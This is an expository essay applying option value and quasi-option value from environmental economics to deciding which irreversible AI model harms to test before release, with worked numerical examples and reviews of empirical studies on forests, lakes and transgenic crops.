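# Option value and quasi-option value as reasons to test irreversible AI harms first

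## The question and the ideas it borrows

Option value and quasi-option value are economists' terms for the worth of keeping a choice open. Economists developed the ideas from the 1960s onwards while studying parks, rivers and forests, where a government had to decide whether to develop land it could never restore. The same ideas bear on the order in which people should test a new AI model for the harms it might cause.

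A developer with a finished model and a release date may have only a few weeks and a small staff for testing. The model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, write software with security holes, make fraud cheaper or give bad medical advice. A serious test for any one of these harms occupies specialists who cannot work on the others at the same time. Government institutes and outside evaluators face the same shortage. Whatever order testers choose, some harms will probably still be untested on release day.

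A common proposal is to test for irreversible harms first, and some published testing criteria already reflect it. An irreversible harm is one that, once it has happened, nobody can undo without unacceptable losses, if at all, even by removing its cause. If a released model writes insecure code, the developer can correct the model and its customers can repair their software, at some expense, but if the model has helped to start an epidemic, withdrawing it won't bring back the people who died. A warning before release therefore seems to be worth more for the epidemic than for the code, although an epidemic is also far larger than a software fault, and size is a separate reason for testing. The irreversibility premium is the extra priority a harm receives in a testing order because it is irreversible.

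The intuition holds only when three conditions are met. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis, lists them as uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn by waiting. A developer that already knew what its model would do would have nothing to learn by waiting. If it could easily undo the harm, it could release the model, watch for problems and correct them. And if nothing could reveal what the model would do before the release decision, holding it back would delay the release without teaching the developer anything.

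It is less clear how much irreversibility itself matters, and the OECD chapter reports that economists disagree about it. Some think that uncertainty and learning matter most, and that irreversibility adds little. If they are right, the premium for irreversibility should be small, and testers should mostly look for tests that would teach them something they can use.

### Wild rivers and public forests

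The word "option" entered environmental economics in the 1960s. In 1964, the economist Burton Weisbrod pointed out that some people expect to visit a national park one day but never do. They might still pay something to keep the park there, as Livermore recounts in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, a paper on offshore oil leases. Three years later, John Krutilla wrote about people's willingness to pay to keep an option to use such a place.

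A harder puzzle came from a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho, which Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, describe as one origin of the theory. Cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam on average, even after accounting for uncertainty. The dam would take away a wild river for centuries, but this seemed to make no difference to the result, so the analysis was missing some drawback of acting irreversibly.

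Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, explain why knocking down a dam that proves a mistake would not restore the valley. The banks of a full reservoir soak up water and can slide in when the level drops, as they did at the Brownlee Reservoir in the upper reaches of Hells Canyon. Sediment also settles in the still water. Once the dam is gone, the river runs over different ground, where a different set of plants and animals will establish itself.

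Fisher and Krutilla judge whether a decision is irreversible by its consequences, and they treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. A manufacturer that makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month, so the mistake costs little. Congress could repeal the law that protects Yellowstone's geysers if the country ever badly needed the energy beneath them. But if a power industry drew off the superheated water, the underground pressure would eventually fall and the eruptions would end, and no later law could restart them. Fisher and Krutilla also accept Weisbrod's point that a consequence can count as irreversible even when restoration is possible, if restoration would cost too much or take too long.

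In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined what follows when the environmental costs of an activity are uncertain. Their example, as Livermore reports it, is a virgin redwood forest that a planner can keep for wilderness recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Logging in the first of two periods rules out preserving the forest in the second. If the planner keeps the forest at first, they can still log it in the second period, when they will know more about what the standing forest is worth.

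If the planner keeps the forest and then learns that it is worth little, logging can start next period, and the mistake has cost one period's timber income. If the planner allows logging and then learns that the forest was very valuable, it is too late to use that information. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who overlooks this difference will undervalue preservation and develop too readily. In Fisher and Krutilla's restatement, preservation is more likely to be the best choice where time brings information than where it does not. Development therefore needs a stronger case, but a good enough project will still justify it.

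Claude Henry independently reached much the same conclusion in the same year, using the example of a planned ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined the habit of replacing each uncertain quantity with its average and then choosing as if the average were certain. Planners who do this choose the irreversible option more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. Henry called this result the "irreversibility effect".

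The effect holds when the choice is all or nothing, such as logging a whole redwood forest or none of it. Fisher and Krutilla report later work by Michael Hanemann showing that it can fail when the planner may develop any fraction of the land. An AI developer that can release a model to a few hundred customers first is closer to Hanemann's case than to the all-or-nothing choice.

### Three values with one name

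Economists use "option value" for at least three different quantities. Confusing them leads to wrong arguments about testing, so it helps to separate them early.

The oldest of these ideas is option value in the risk-premium sense. It is the most a person would pay today to guarantee access to a park they may or may not want to visit in ten years, minus the benefit they expect, on average, from visiting. The difference comes from the person's attitude to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls this option value static, since the person never learns anything and then decides again. It can be negative. Livermore gives the case of someone with an uncertain income who will want the park more if rich than if poor. Guaranteed access would benefit this person mainly when they are already doing well, so if they are cautious they will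 pay less for it than the average benefit. Preservation can also carry risks, as Fisher and Krutilla observe, since leaving a river without a dam may mean floods or power failures.

Arrow and Fisher identified quasi-option value, adding the "quasi" to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. It is the gain from expecting to learn before the later decision, given that nobody takes the irreversible act now. It is dynamic, because it requires two decision points with new information arriving between them. It does not depend on risk aversion, and it cannot be negative, because a planner can always ignore the information. Henry studied the same quantity but called it "option value", as Fisher and Hanemann (1986) note in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. That name made it easier to confuse with Weisbrod's idea.

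The words "given that" in the definition matter because they make quasi-option value conditional on waiting. Fisher and Krutilla show that it can be positive even when the right decision is to develop at once. A planner who waited would learn something valuable, but the forgone profits might be worth more. Positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough on its own to justify delaying development or holding back an AI model.

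The Dixit–Pindyck option value comes from the study of business investment and takes its name from a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can build a factory now or wait a year and see what happens to the price of its product. The option value is the highest payoff the firm can expect if it may build now or later, using what it learns, minus the highest payoff it can expect if it must build now or never. Like quasi-option value, it is dynamic, does not require risk aversion and is never negative. Unlike quasi-option value, it is zero whenever building at once is the best plan, because the freedom to wait then adds nothing.

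Fisher argued that these last two ideas are formally equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reports that Paul Mensink and Till Requate showed in 2005 that they differ, and sets out the exact relation between them. Traeger's account is more convincing, and one source of the error is in Fisher's own derivation. Fisher lets the planner who ignores learning develop the land in the second period, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's now-or-never investor has no second chance. Fisher's comparison therefore omits the gain from still being able to act later without any new information, which Traeger calls the simple option value. An AI developer that could release next month and earn nearly as much as today has some simple option value even if it expects to learn nothing by then.

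Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are the relevant concepts for testing because both concern learning. A developer that holds a model back because it dislikes gambling may have good reasons, but those reasons fall under the risk-premium concept and don't involve learning from tests. Quasi-option value also isn't an extra harm that testers could add to the damage from an accident. The OECD chapter makes this point about forests, explaining that quasi-option value measures what a planner gains by deciding in a better way and isn't part of the forest's value.

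### From land to models

In the AI case, releasing the model corresponds to building the dam or logging the forest, holding it back corresponds to preservation, and the model's unknown harm corresponds to the unknown worth of the wild land. Much of the logic still applies, because a developer that waits can still release the model next month, but once it has released the model it cannot go back and prevent what the model has already done.

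A dam is hard to remove, but an AI model may be easy to remove. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within the hour, although a company that has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. In either case, the harm done before the withdrawal remains. The useful measure is therefore the irrecoverable share, ρ, which is the fraction of the total harm that occurs before someone notices the cause and withdraws it. A fully irreversible harm has a ρ of 1, and a fully correctable one has a ρ of 0.

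This makes speed of detection part of irreversibility, which the example of a dam tends to obscure. Fisher and Krutilla gave the example of the gases then used in refrigerators. The gas escapes mainly from decaying equipment, some time after the owner has scrapped it, and the thinner ozone layer takes longer still to cause detectable skin cancer. By the time anyone can see the damage, much more is already bound to follow. A model whose harms surface slowly would have a high ρ for the same reason, even if the developer could withdraw it in a minute.

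The larger difference is where the information comes from. For the land models, Fisher and Hanemann explicitly assume that knowledge comes with the passage of time or from a separate research programme, and that the planner's choice has no effect on it. The planner does not pay for the research or choose its subject. With an AI model, somebody has to commit staff and money to a test and accept a delay, and the resulting information mostly concerns the one harm that the test's designers had in mind.

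Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for preserving a forest. They did not address what to study first when there isn't time to study everything, which is the question testers face. To decide which harm to test first, testers need to compare the value of each test. That value is the expected result of testing before deciding on release, minus the expected result of the best choice without the test. An irreversible harm with only a poor test available could easily rank below a correctable harm with a good one.

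The land models set aside one kind of learning. A developer can learn some things about an AI model while holding it back (learning by waiting), but other facts may come to light only when large numbers of people use it (learning by release). Fisher and Krutilla thought it plausible to ignore the second kind for wild land, since the medicinal value of a rare plant is discovered through research, not by clearing its habitat. They conceded that where development itself produces the information, some development can be right even though it may turn out to be an irreversible mistake. It is much less obvious that learning by release can be ignored for AI.

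### A numerical example

An invented case makes these ideas easier to compare. A developer has one model, one harm to worry about and one test for that harm. The units are arbitrary and measure benefit to everyone affected.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Release now | Benefit of 10; with probability 0.08, also a harm of 100 |
| Release after a test | Benefit of 9 |
| Never release | 0 |

Releasing after a test is worth 1 unit less than releasing now, to account for the cost of the test and what users lose by waiting. The 0.08 represents uncertainty, since the developer does not know whether this model is one of the roughly one in twelve that would do the damage. The parameter ρ represents irreversibility. It sets how much of the 100 remains if the developer releases the model, notices the harm and withdraws the model. The developer learns from the test. In the simplest version, ρ is 1,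 so withdrawal saves nothing, and the test reveals for certain whether the harm would follow, in time to cancel the release.

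## How to calculate the value of waiting to learn

The calculation requires two dates, with one decision at each. Traeger's version separates what a decision maker will still be able to do later from what they will know by then. His steps apply unchanged to a developer with a finished model.

At the first date, the developer either releases the model (x₁ = 1) or holds it back (x₁ = 0). A developer that held back decides again at the second date, and either releases (x₂ = 1) or never does (x₂ = 0). A developer that released at the first date cannot undo the release, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. Irreversibility enters the calculation only through this restriction, which corresponds to ρ = 1.

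The letter θ stands for what the developer doesn't know at the first date but learns by the second. In the invented example, θ has two possible values: the model is harmless (probability 0.92) or harmful (probability 0.08). The total payoff is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where u₁ is the payoff from the developer's choice at the first date and u₂ is the payoff at the second, already discounted for the delay.

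### Four values from one decision

Releasing at once has a single value, because no later choice depends on what the developer learns:

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

E[ ] means the average over the possible values of θ, each weighted by its probability. In the example, the developer gets 10 if the model is harmless and 10 − 100 = −90 if it is harmful, so V(1) = 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2.

Holding back has three values, depending on what the developer can do at the second date and what they know by then. Traeger labels them l for learning, p for postponement and n for now or never.

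A developer that expects to learn will choose at the second date with θ in view:

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}]

The developer has to pick the better action for each possible θ before taking the average. If the test shows that the model is harmless, they release it and gain 9. If it shows that the model is harmful, they cancel the release and get 0. The average payoff is 0.92 × 9 = 8.28.

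A developer that can postpone but expects no information has to do things the other way round, averaging first and choosing afterwards:

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}

If the developer waits but learns nothing, as if they had paid for a test and never looked at the result, a late release brings 9 minus an expected harm of 8, which is 1. Never releasing brings 0, so the developer releases late.

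The last case is a developer that must release now or never. If they hold back, the matter is closed:

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] = 0

| First decision | Second decision | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release | None | 2 |
| Hold back | Release or not, knowing the test result | 8.28 |
| Hold back | Release or not, knowing nothing new | 1 |
| Hold back | None | 0 |

Each option value that involves two dates is the difference between two of these four numbers. Quasi-option value is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), or 8.28 − 1 = 7.28. Simple option value is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), or 1 − 0 = 1. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the larger of Vˡ(0) and V(1) minus the larger of Vⁿ(0) and V(1), or 8.28 − 2 = 6.28.

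A quick calculation confirms the first of these. A developer that waited and learned nothing would release the model anyway, so the test changes its decision only if the model is harmful. In that case, which has probability 0.08, the developer avoids a net loss of 91 (the harm of 100 minus the benefit of 9). The expected gain is therefore 0.08 × 91, which is again 7.28. A less reliable test, or a harm that the developer could partly undo, would lower the figure.

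### Why learning cannot have a negative value

The term u₁(0) appears in both Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0), so it drops out of the difference:

Quasi-option value = E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}] − max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}

The value of waiting to learn is the average of the best results minus the best average result, or E[max] − max[E]. Fisher cites Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about curves that bend upwards, to show that this value cannot be negative. For any such curve, the average of its heights at several points is at least as great as its height at the average point.

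The theorem is easy to picture here because the example has only two possible results. Late release brings either 9 or −91, with a probability-weighted average of 1. The developer can cancel to turn any negative result into zero, so they receive max{0, y}, where y is the result of releasing. The graph of this function is flat for negative y and then climbs at 45 degrees. A straight line from (−91, 0) to (9, 9) passes above the bend. At the average, y = 1, the line's height is 8.28 and the graph's is 1. The gap between them, 7.28, is the quasi-option value.

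None of this depends on risk aversion. A risk-neutral developer would be indifferent between a certain 1 and the gamble between 9 and −91, but would still give up as much as 7.28 to learn how the gamble will turn out before deciding whether to accept it. The graph bends because the developer can cancel, and it would bend in the same place for someone who enjoyed gambling.

Quasi-option value can be zero, though. If the harm were 5 instead of 100, a harmful model released late would still bring 9 − 5 = 4. The developer would release the model whatever the test showed, so the result would be of no use to them.

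Quasi-option value rises with the probability of harm up to a point, then falls. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) translates it into financial terms and finds that it equals the smaller of two quantities: the value of being able to go ahead if the news is good (a call option) and the value of being able to get out if the news is bad (a put option). In the example, the first is 0.92 × 9 = 8.28 and the second is 0.08 × 91 = 7.28, so quasi-option value is 7.28. As the probability of harm rises, the first quantity shrinks and the second grows. They are equal at a probability of 0.09, where quasi-option value peaks and a developer without information would be indifferent between releasing late and never releasing. A developer who is already nearly sure that a model is safe, or nearly sure that it is dangerous, gains little from confirmation.

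### When to release at once

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the net present value, which is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting. In the example, it is V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 2, which is positive, so the ordinary rule favours release.

Traeger's rule sets a higher bar. The developer should act now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

The rule can be proved by subtraction. Quasi-option value and simple option value add up to Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is how much more an informed developer gains than one who shelves the model for good. Net present value is V(1) − Vⁿ(0). Both expressions subtract Vⁿ(0), so the rule compares Vˡ(0), the value of holding back, with V(1), the value of releasing. In the example these are 8.28 and 2, so holding back is much better. Immediate release would be better only if delay did much more harm, reducing the benefit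 of a tested release from 9 to below about 2.2.

The same example with other probabilities of harm shows how the quantities move against each other.

| Probability of harm | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck option value | Better first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 8 | 0.91 | 0 | Release |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4 | 4.55 | 3.55 | Hold back |
| 0.08 | 2 | 1 | 7.28 | 6.28 | Hold back |
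| 0.12 | −2 | 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 | Hold back |

At a probability of 0.01, the developer would still learn something of value from the test, but releasing at once is the better choice. Delay brings a certain loss of 1, while the test has a one in a hundred chance of saving 91, an expected saving of only 0.91. Testing first is better only if the probability is above one in 91, or about 1.1 per cent.

In the row for 0.05, waiting is better because holding back is worth 8.55, while the net present value of releasing now is 5. Comparing net present value only with the quasi-option value of 4.55 would wrongly favor release, because it treats the whole 5 as lost by waiting. A developer that waits can still release later and loses only 1 of the 5. Simple option value accounts for the other 4. Traeger therefore says that net present value must exceed quasi-option value for acting now to be justified,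 but that this condition is not sufficient.

In the last row, the model is too dangerous to release untested at either date. Without a test, the developer would shelve it and users would get nothing. With a perfect test, the prospect is worth 7.92, because the model is probably harmless. Waiting to learn can therefore lead to a release as well as prevent one.

### The dispute over the two option values

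The table also settles most of the argument about whether quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value are the same, because they have the same value in the last row and different values in the other three.

Fisher's proof that they are always equal has a second flaw, besides giving a second chance to an investor who should have none. He subtracts the best an investor can do without learning, max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)}, from the best they can do with it, max{V(1), Vˡ(0)}. He then cancels the terms that appear in both, which leaves E[max] − max[E]. But this cancellation is valid only if both maxima fall on the same choice. In the example, the best choice with learning is to hold back, which is worth 8.28, while the best choice without it is to release at once, which is worth 2. The true difference is therefore 6.28, but Fisher's shortened formula gives 7.28.

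In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate point out the flaws in this proof and instead divide the Dixit–Pindyck value into two parts. The first is the value of new information, which is exactly quasi-option value, and the second is a value of postponement that has nothing to do with uncertainty. In Traeger's notation the second part is Vᵖ(0) − V(1), which in the example is 1 − 2 = −1, the unit that the developer loses by releasing later. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 7.28 gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of 6.28. The postponement part is what someone gains or loses when they have to wait, whether or not waiting suits them. It is negative here, so it isn't an option value.

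Their division works where holding back is best with learning and releasing is best for someone who must act now or never. Traeger extends it to every case:

Dixit–Pindyck option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − [net present value]₊ − [Vˡ(0) − V(1)]₋

The small plus sign means that a negative number in the brackets counts as zero, and the small minus sign means that a positive number counts as zero. The first subtraction removes what the developer could have earned by releasing at once. The second changes the total only when holding back is the worse choice. It keeps the total from falling below zero, since nobody has to use an option. For a probability of harm of 0.01, the sum is 0.91 + 8 − 9 + 0.09 = 0.

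*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014), the published version of the paper, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning, given preservation, and the Dixit–Pindyck value as the net value of preservation, given learning. According to the finance paper, Fisher conceded in a 2005 reply that the two are equal only in special cases, so the participants in the dispute now agree.

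The confusion over terms has lasted longer. The OECD chapter reports Traeger's proof that the two concepts are distinct, then defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving for ever. This is actually the Dixit–Pindyck value. The chapter's conclusion then states that economists came to recognise the two concepts as the same. A figure for quasi-option value in the applied literature may therefore be either value, so it helps to check which subtraction produced it.

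There is still disagreement about whether the Dixit–Pindyck value or quasi-option value is more useful. The finance paper recommends dropping quasi-option value, citing an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. The widget's price is 200 this year, and from next year it will be either 300 or 100 for ever, with equal chances. Interest is 10 per cent. Building at once is worth 600, building next year whatever the price is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 773. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 173, and because it is positive, the firm should wait. Quasi-option value is 227, which is far below the 600 from building at once, so on its own it would suggest not waiting.

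The paper also objects that quasi-option value leaves out what the firm gives up this year. In the shared example too, if immediate release were worth 2 units more to users because they needed the model urgently, the Dixit–Pindyck value would drop from 6.28 to 4.28, but quasi-option value would stay at 7.28.

Both objections are correct, and for a decision about release the Dixit–Pindyck value is the safer single number. In the shared example, it is also the value of the test. But quasi-option value measures how much of the gain from holding back comes from what the developer finds out. Traeger similarly finds the Dixit–Pindyck value more straightforward as a decision rule, and the pair of quasi-option value and simple option value more informative about the trade-off. In the example, the Dixit–Pindyck value of 6.28 combines a loss of 1 from delay with a gain of 7.28 from information. Seeing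 those two figures separately would help a developer decide whether to look for a quicker test or a better one.

### A conditional value of information

Michael Hanemann gave quasi-option value the interpretation that most economists now use. According to Fisher, he showed that it is a value of information, conditional on holding back. In the example, a developer already committed to holding back would pay up to 7.28 for the test result, because they would get only 1 without it. A developer still free to release today would pay at most 6.28, because they could get 2 without the test.

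In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, but says it is bounded by that value. The finance paper takes this to mean that quasi-option value is never smaller than the Dixit–Pindyck value, and disputes it. The exception is a project that would lose money today but should make money later. Suppose immediate release were worth only 7 before any harm, perhaps because the developer had not yet trained its support staff. Releasing now would then bring an expected −1. Someone who had to decide now or never would do best to abandon the model, so the Dixit–Pindyck value would be the full 8.28, while the quasi-option value would be 7.28. The exception is narrow, but it would cover a launch that is simply premature.

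Hanemann's caveat about partial development, also in the 1989 paper, matters more for AI. If the developer could release the model to a tenth of its customers first, and each customer brought the same share of the benefit and of the harm, it should still hold back completely, because each tenth released early would lose it a tenth of the 6.28.

But customers are rarely alike. Suppose the tenth of customers who need the model most account for half of its benefit and only a tenth of its harm. Giving it to them at once is worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. Making them wait for the test is worth 0.92 × 4.5 = 4.14. The developer does slightly better by releasing the model to this group now and holding it back from everyone else, even if the developer learns nothing from the early release.

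In this setting, learning still cannot have a negative value at any given size of first release. But that value may not fall steadily as the first release grows, so the prospect of learning no longer necessarily favours the smallest release. A developer considering staged access therefore has to calculate the value of each stage, rather than compare just two values or rely on a single quasi-option value.

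### How large the value has proved in practice

The theory doesn't determine how large these values are. In the shared example, the quasi-option value is more than three times the net present value, but only because the numbers were invented to make the effect plain. Economists have tried to measure these values in a few real cases, but their methods differ so much that the results are hard to compare.

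Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, asked how much primary forest the country should keep in its humid region. They focused on nonuse benefits, which people get from a forest's existence without cutting or visiting it. These benefits are uncertain, and in the model they grow over time. They used stochastic dynamic programming, which finds the best decision at each date by first working out the best decisions at later dates under every outcome. The answer therefore automatically includes quasi-option value.

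Uncertainty substantially strengthened the case for conservation. But the upward trend in the benefits, and payments from other countries for the good the forest does them, had more effect on how much forest to keep. Without such payments, further deforestation could be justified. According to the OECD chapter, an earlier study by Albers and colleagues supports this ranking, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it holds generally. If it does, an analyst with limited time would do better to estimate the main benefits and harms properly than to refine the option value.

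The second approach is to ask people. Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling argued that someone who buys now, when they could wait and learn more, gives up a chance to avoid a bad purchase and so will want a lower price. They called this reduction a commitment cost, which is the buyer's counterpart of quasi-option value.

Corrigan (2001), in *The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay*, tested the idea at Clear Lake in northern Iowa. In the autumn of 2000, a survey went to 900 randomly chosen households in the two towns on the shore. It described a plan to clean up the lake and asked whether people would vote for it at a stated cost. Some read that this was the last chance to vote. Others read that if the plan failed, research would continue for one or five years, and they would then vote again with the new findings. The survey also varied the uncertainty about how clear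 the water would become. In some versions the clean-up would make objects visible 6 to 8 feet under water, and in others 2 to 12 feet.

Corrigan kept a little over 300 replies after discarding unusable ones and those from people who had misunderstood or disbelieved the question. People facing their last chance to vote would pay 1,152 dollars on average, and people who could vote again would pay 665. The difference of 487 dollars, about 42 per cent of the higher figure, was statistically significant.

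The other prediction failed. Commitment cost should be larger when people are less certain of what they will get, since they then have more to learn. Among people who could vote again, those who faced the wider range of outcomes offered more rather than less, 877 dollars against 512, although the difference was not significant. Corrigan suggests that the survey varied the wrong uncertainty. It changed how clear the water might become, but people may have been unsure how much they would enjoy a clearer lake. That is possible, but the prediction was central to the theory, so its failure weakens the result. Respondents told of a second vote might also have refused the first simply because a refusal was no longer final.

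Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008), in *Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment*, again found that people who could delay and learn would pay significantly less. The OECD chapter reports a commitment cost of more than 75 per cent of average willingness to pay, from a sample of 158 people that it calls rather small. The estimate is not stable, since the share went from about two-fifths to over three-quarters between two analyses of the same lake. It is safer to conclude that people respond to the chance to learn in the direction the theory predicts, and perhaps strongly.

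The OECD chapter describes another such survey, by Elisabetta Strazzera and colleagues, about a coastal wetland near a city in Sardinia. Residents who learned that further research might reveal more about the wetland's scientific and cultural value said they would pay extra for plans that avoided irreversible steps. These surveys record answers to hypothetical questions, so they don't show how much anyone would gain by waiting.

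### Transgenic crops

The closest of these cases to releasing an AI model is releasing genetically modified crops, where a regulator has to decide whether to allow a new product. From 1998 the European Union in effect stopped approving them. In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002) examined whether that was right for a sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller. Farmers would save on weed control only while they planted the beet, but its genes might spread to wild relatives and would then keep spreading even if planting stopped.

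Demont and his colleagues used the methods of Dixit and Pindyck. They treated permission to release the crop as an option that the EU could use at any time, and let the farmers' gains drift up and down at random from year to year. Under these assumptions, the reversible gains have to exceed the irreversible costs by a factor called the hurdle rate to justify release, and this factor rises with the uncertainty. Nobody knew the irreversible costs, so the team calculated how large they would have to be for the moratorium to be correct, and got about 1 euro a year per household. Keeping the moratorium cost about 169 million euros a year in lost gains.

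One euro per household looks like a low threshold because the cost is spread over every household in Europe. In *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, the same three economists expressed the tolerable cost by area, as 50 to 212 euros a year for each hectare of the beet, depending on the country. This makes the threshold look higher, and they doubted that the environmental damage would be so great. The calculation gives a regulator a figure to compare the harm with, but the regulator must still find out how large the harm is.

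Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs) and other Benefits*, applied the method to two kinds of modified maize. They found that each euro of irreversible cost in the Netherlands required about 5.50 euros of benefit to justify release. France was giving up about 62 million euros a year on insect-resistant maize and 29 million on maize that tolerates weedkiller by waiting. Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006) put the loss to the whole EU at about 309 million euros a year for three modified crops.

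It would be wrong to apply a hurdle of 5.50, which would be a large premium for irreversibility, to AI testing. Wesseler and his colleagues estimated their hurdle rates from past movements in farmers' profit margins, so a regulator who waits learns whether the crop will be profitable, but not whether its genes will spread. For a developer with a possibly dangerous model, the important uncertainty is about the harm. The little evidence on this kind of uncertainty suggests a smaller effect. *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops* examines uncertainty about how pests become resistant to the crops and finds that it matters less than one would expect.

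Such estimates have long been scarce. In 2001 Corrigan could name only one published attempt to measure quasi-option value against the ordinary benefits, a 1981 survey about mining, and several economists had already criticised its design and theory. The OECD chapter, written many years later, reports only a handful of studies. One reason is that, by definition, an analyst can find quasi-option value only by working out the best plan with learning and comparing it with a plan that ignores learning. The chapter quotes the environmental economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors, who remark that anyone who has found the best plan already knows what to do and doesn't need the number.

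## How to rank harms for testing

A tester choosing between several harms needs to compare the value of each possible test. In the shared example, this is 8.28 with the test minus 2 without it, or 6.28. Quasi-option value is the wrong figure for this comparison because it is conditional on holding the model back.

Engineers and statisticians call this the value of information. *The Last Expectation* (2026), a paper on computing it efficiently, defines it as how much getting information first is expected to reduce the cost of a decision. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) subtracts the cost of each measurement, so that a planner can compare different ways of reducing uncertainty. In the shared example, the fall in benefit from 10 to 9 already includes the cost of the test.

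### The break-even share

We have so far assumed that withdrawing a harmful model saves nothing (ρ = 1). To let ρ vary, we write p for the probability of harm, H for its size, B for the benefit of releasing now and B′ for the benefit of releasing after a test.

A developer that releases without testing can still watch for trouble. If the model is harmless, the developer gets B. If it is harmful, the developer withdraws it after a share ρ of the harm has occurred. Suppose that users have had the same share of the benefit by then. The net loss is ρ(H − B), so:

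Release and watch = (1 − p)B − pρ(H − B)

A developer that runs a perfect test first will release the model only if it is harmless:

Test first = (1 − p)B′

As long as releasing and watching is better than never releasing, the value of the test is the difference between these two lines:

Value of a test = pρ(H − B) − (1 − p)(B − B′)

The first term is the expected loss that the test prevents. The second is what users lose by waiting for a harmless model. In the shared example the value is 7.2ρ − 0.92, so each 0.1 increase in ρ, the irrecoverable share, adds 0.72. Irreversibility affects the ranking only through ρ, so a tester who has estimated ρ has no reason to add a separate bonus for it.

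The test breaks even when its value is zero, which happens at

ρ* = (1 − p)(B − B′) / [p(H − B)]

In the example, the threshold is 0.92 / 7.2, or about 0.13. The developer should test first if more than 13 per cent of the harm would occur before withdrawal, and otherwise release the model and watch.

The break-even share depends heavily on the other numbers. It would be 0.21 if the probability of harm were 0.05, and 0.54 if the probability were 0.02. If the probability is below the threshold of one in 91 found earlier, the break-even share exceeds 1.

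By contrast, the break-even share falls as the harm gets larger, to about 0.01 for a harm of 1,000. Testing a harm of that size with a ρ of only 0.1 is worth 7.0, more than the 6.28 for testing a fully irreversible harm of 100. A rule of testing irreversible harms first would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

### Four harms and a limited staff

To isolate the effect of ρ, suppose four harms each have a probability of 0.08 and a size of 100. Harm A is fully irreversible, and its test takes eight staff-weeks. Harm B is something like insecure code that customers report quickly, so only a tenth of the damage occurs before withdrawal. Harm C might be a kind of fraud that people notice halfway through, and its test takes two staff-weeks. Harm D is as irreversible as A, but the only available test flags harmless and harmful models equally often.

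| Harm | ρ | Release and watch | Test first | Value of the test | Staff-weeks | Value per staff-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.00 | 8.28 | 6.28 | 8 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.28 | −0.20 | – | – |
| C | 0.5 | 5.60 | 8.28 | 2.68 | 2 | 1.34 |
| D | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | – | – |

The developer should release and watch for harm B. The delay from testing would hurt users more than the damage it would prevent, even though harm B is as large and as likely as the others.

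Testing for harm D also brings no gain, but for a different reason. The developer would learn nothing from the result and would release the model late, for an expected value of 1 instead of 2. This is why it makes sense that some published criteria require a harm to be measurable. Although A and D are equally irreversible, the test for A is the most valuable in the table and the test for D is the least valuable.

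Even an accurate test has no value for a decision that no result would change, as *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) also shows with a small numerical example. If a company will keep its release date whatever the testers find, their results have no value for the release decision, though they may still help the company design safeguards.

Whether to test for A or C first depends on how many staff-weeks are available. With two to seven, C is the better choice because the test for A can't be finished. With exactly eight, A is better, even though the last column of the table shows a higher value per staff-week for C (1.34 against 0.79). Testing for A would bring 6.28, while testing for C would bring 2.68 and leave six staff-weeks with no useful work. With ten staff-weeks, the developer can run both tests, for a total of 8.96.

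Value per staff-week is a reliable guide only when there are many small tests. If the developer had four tests like C, eight staff-weeks would yield a total value of 10.72, and the developer would postpone A. With a few large tests, it is safer to list the combinations that fit the budget and pick the one with the highest total value.

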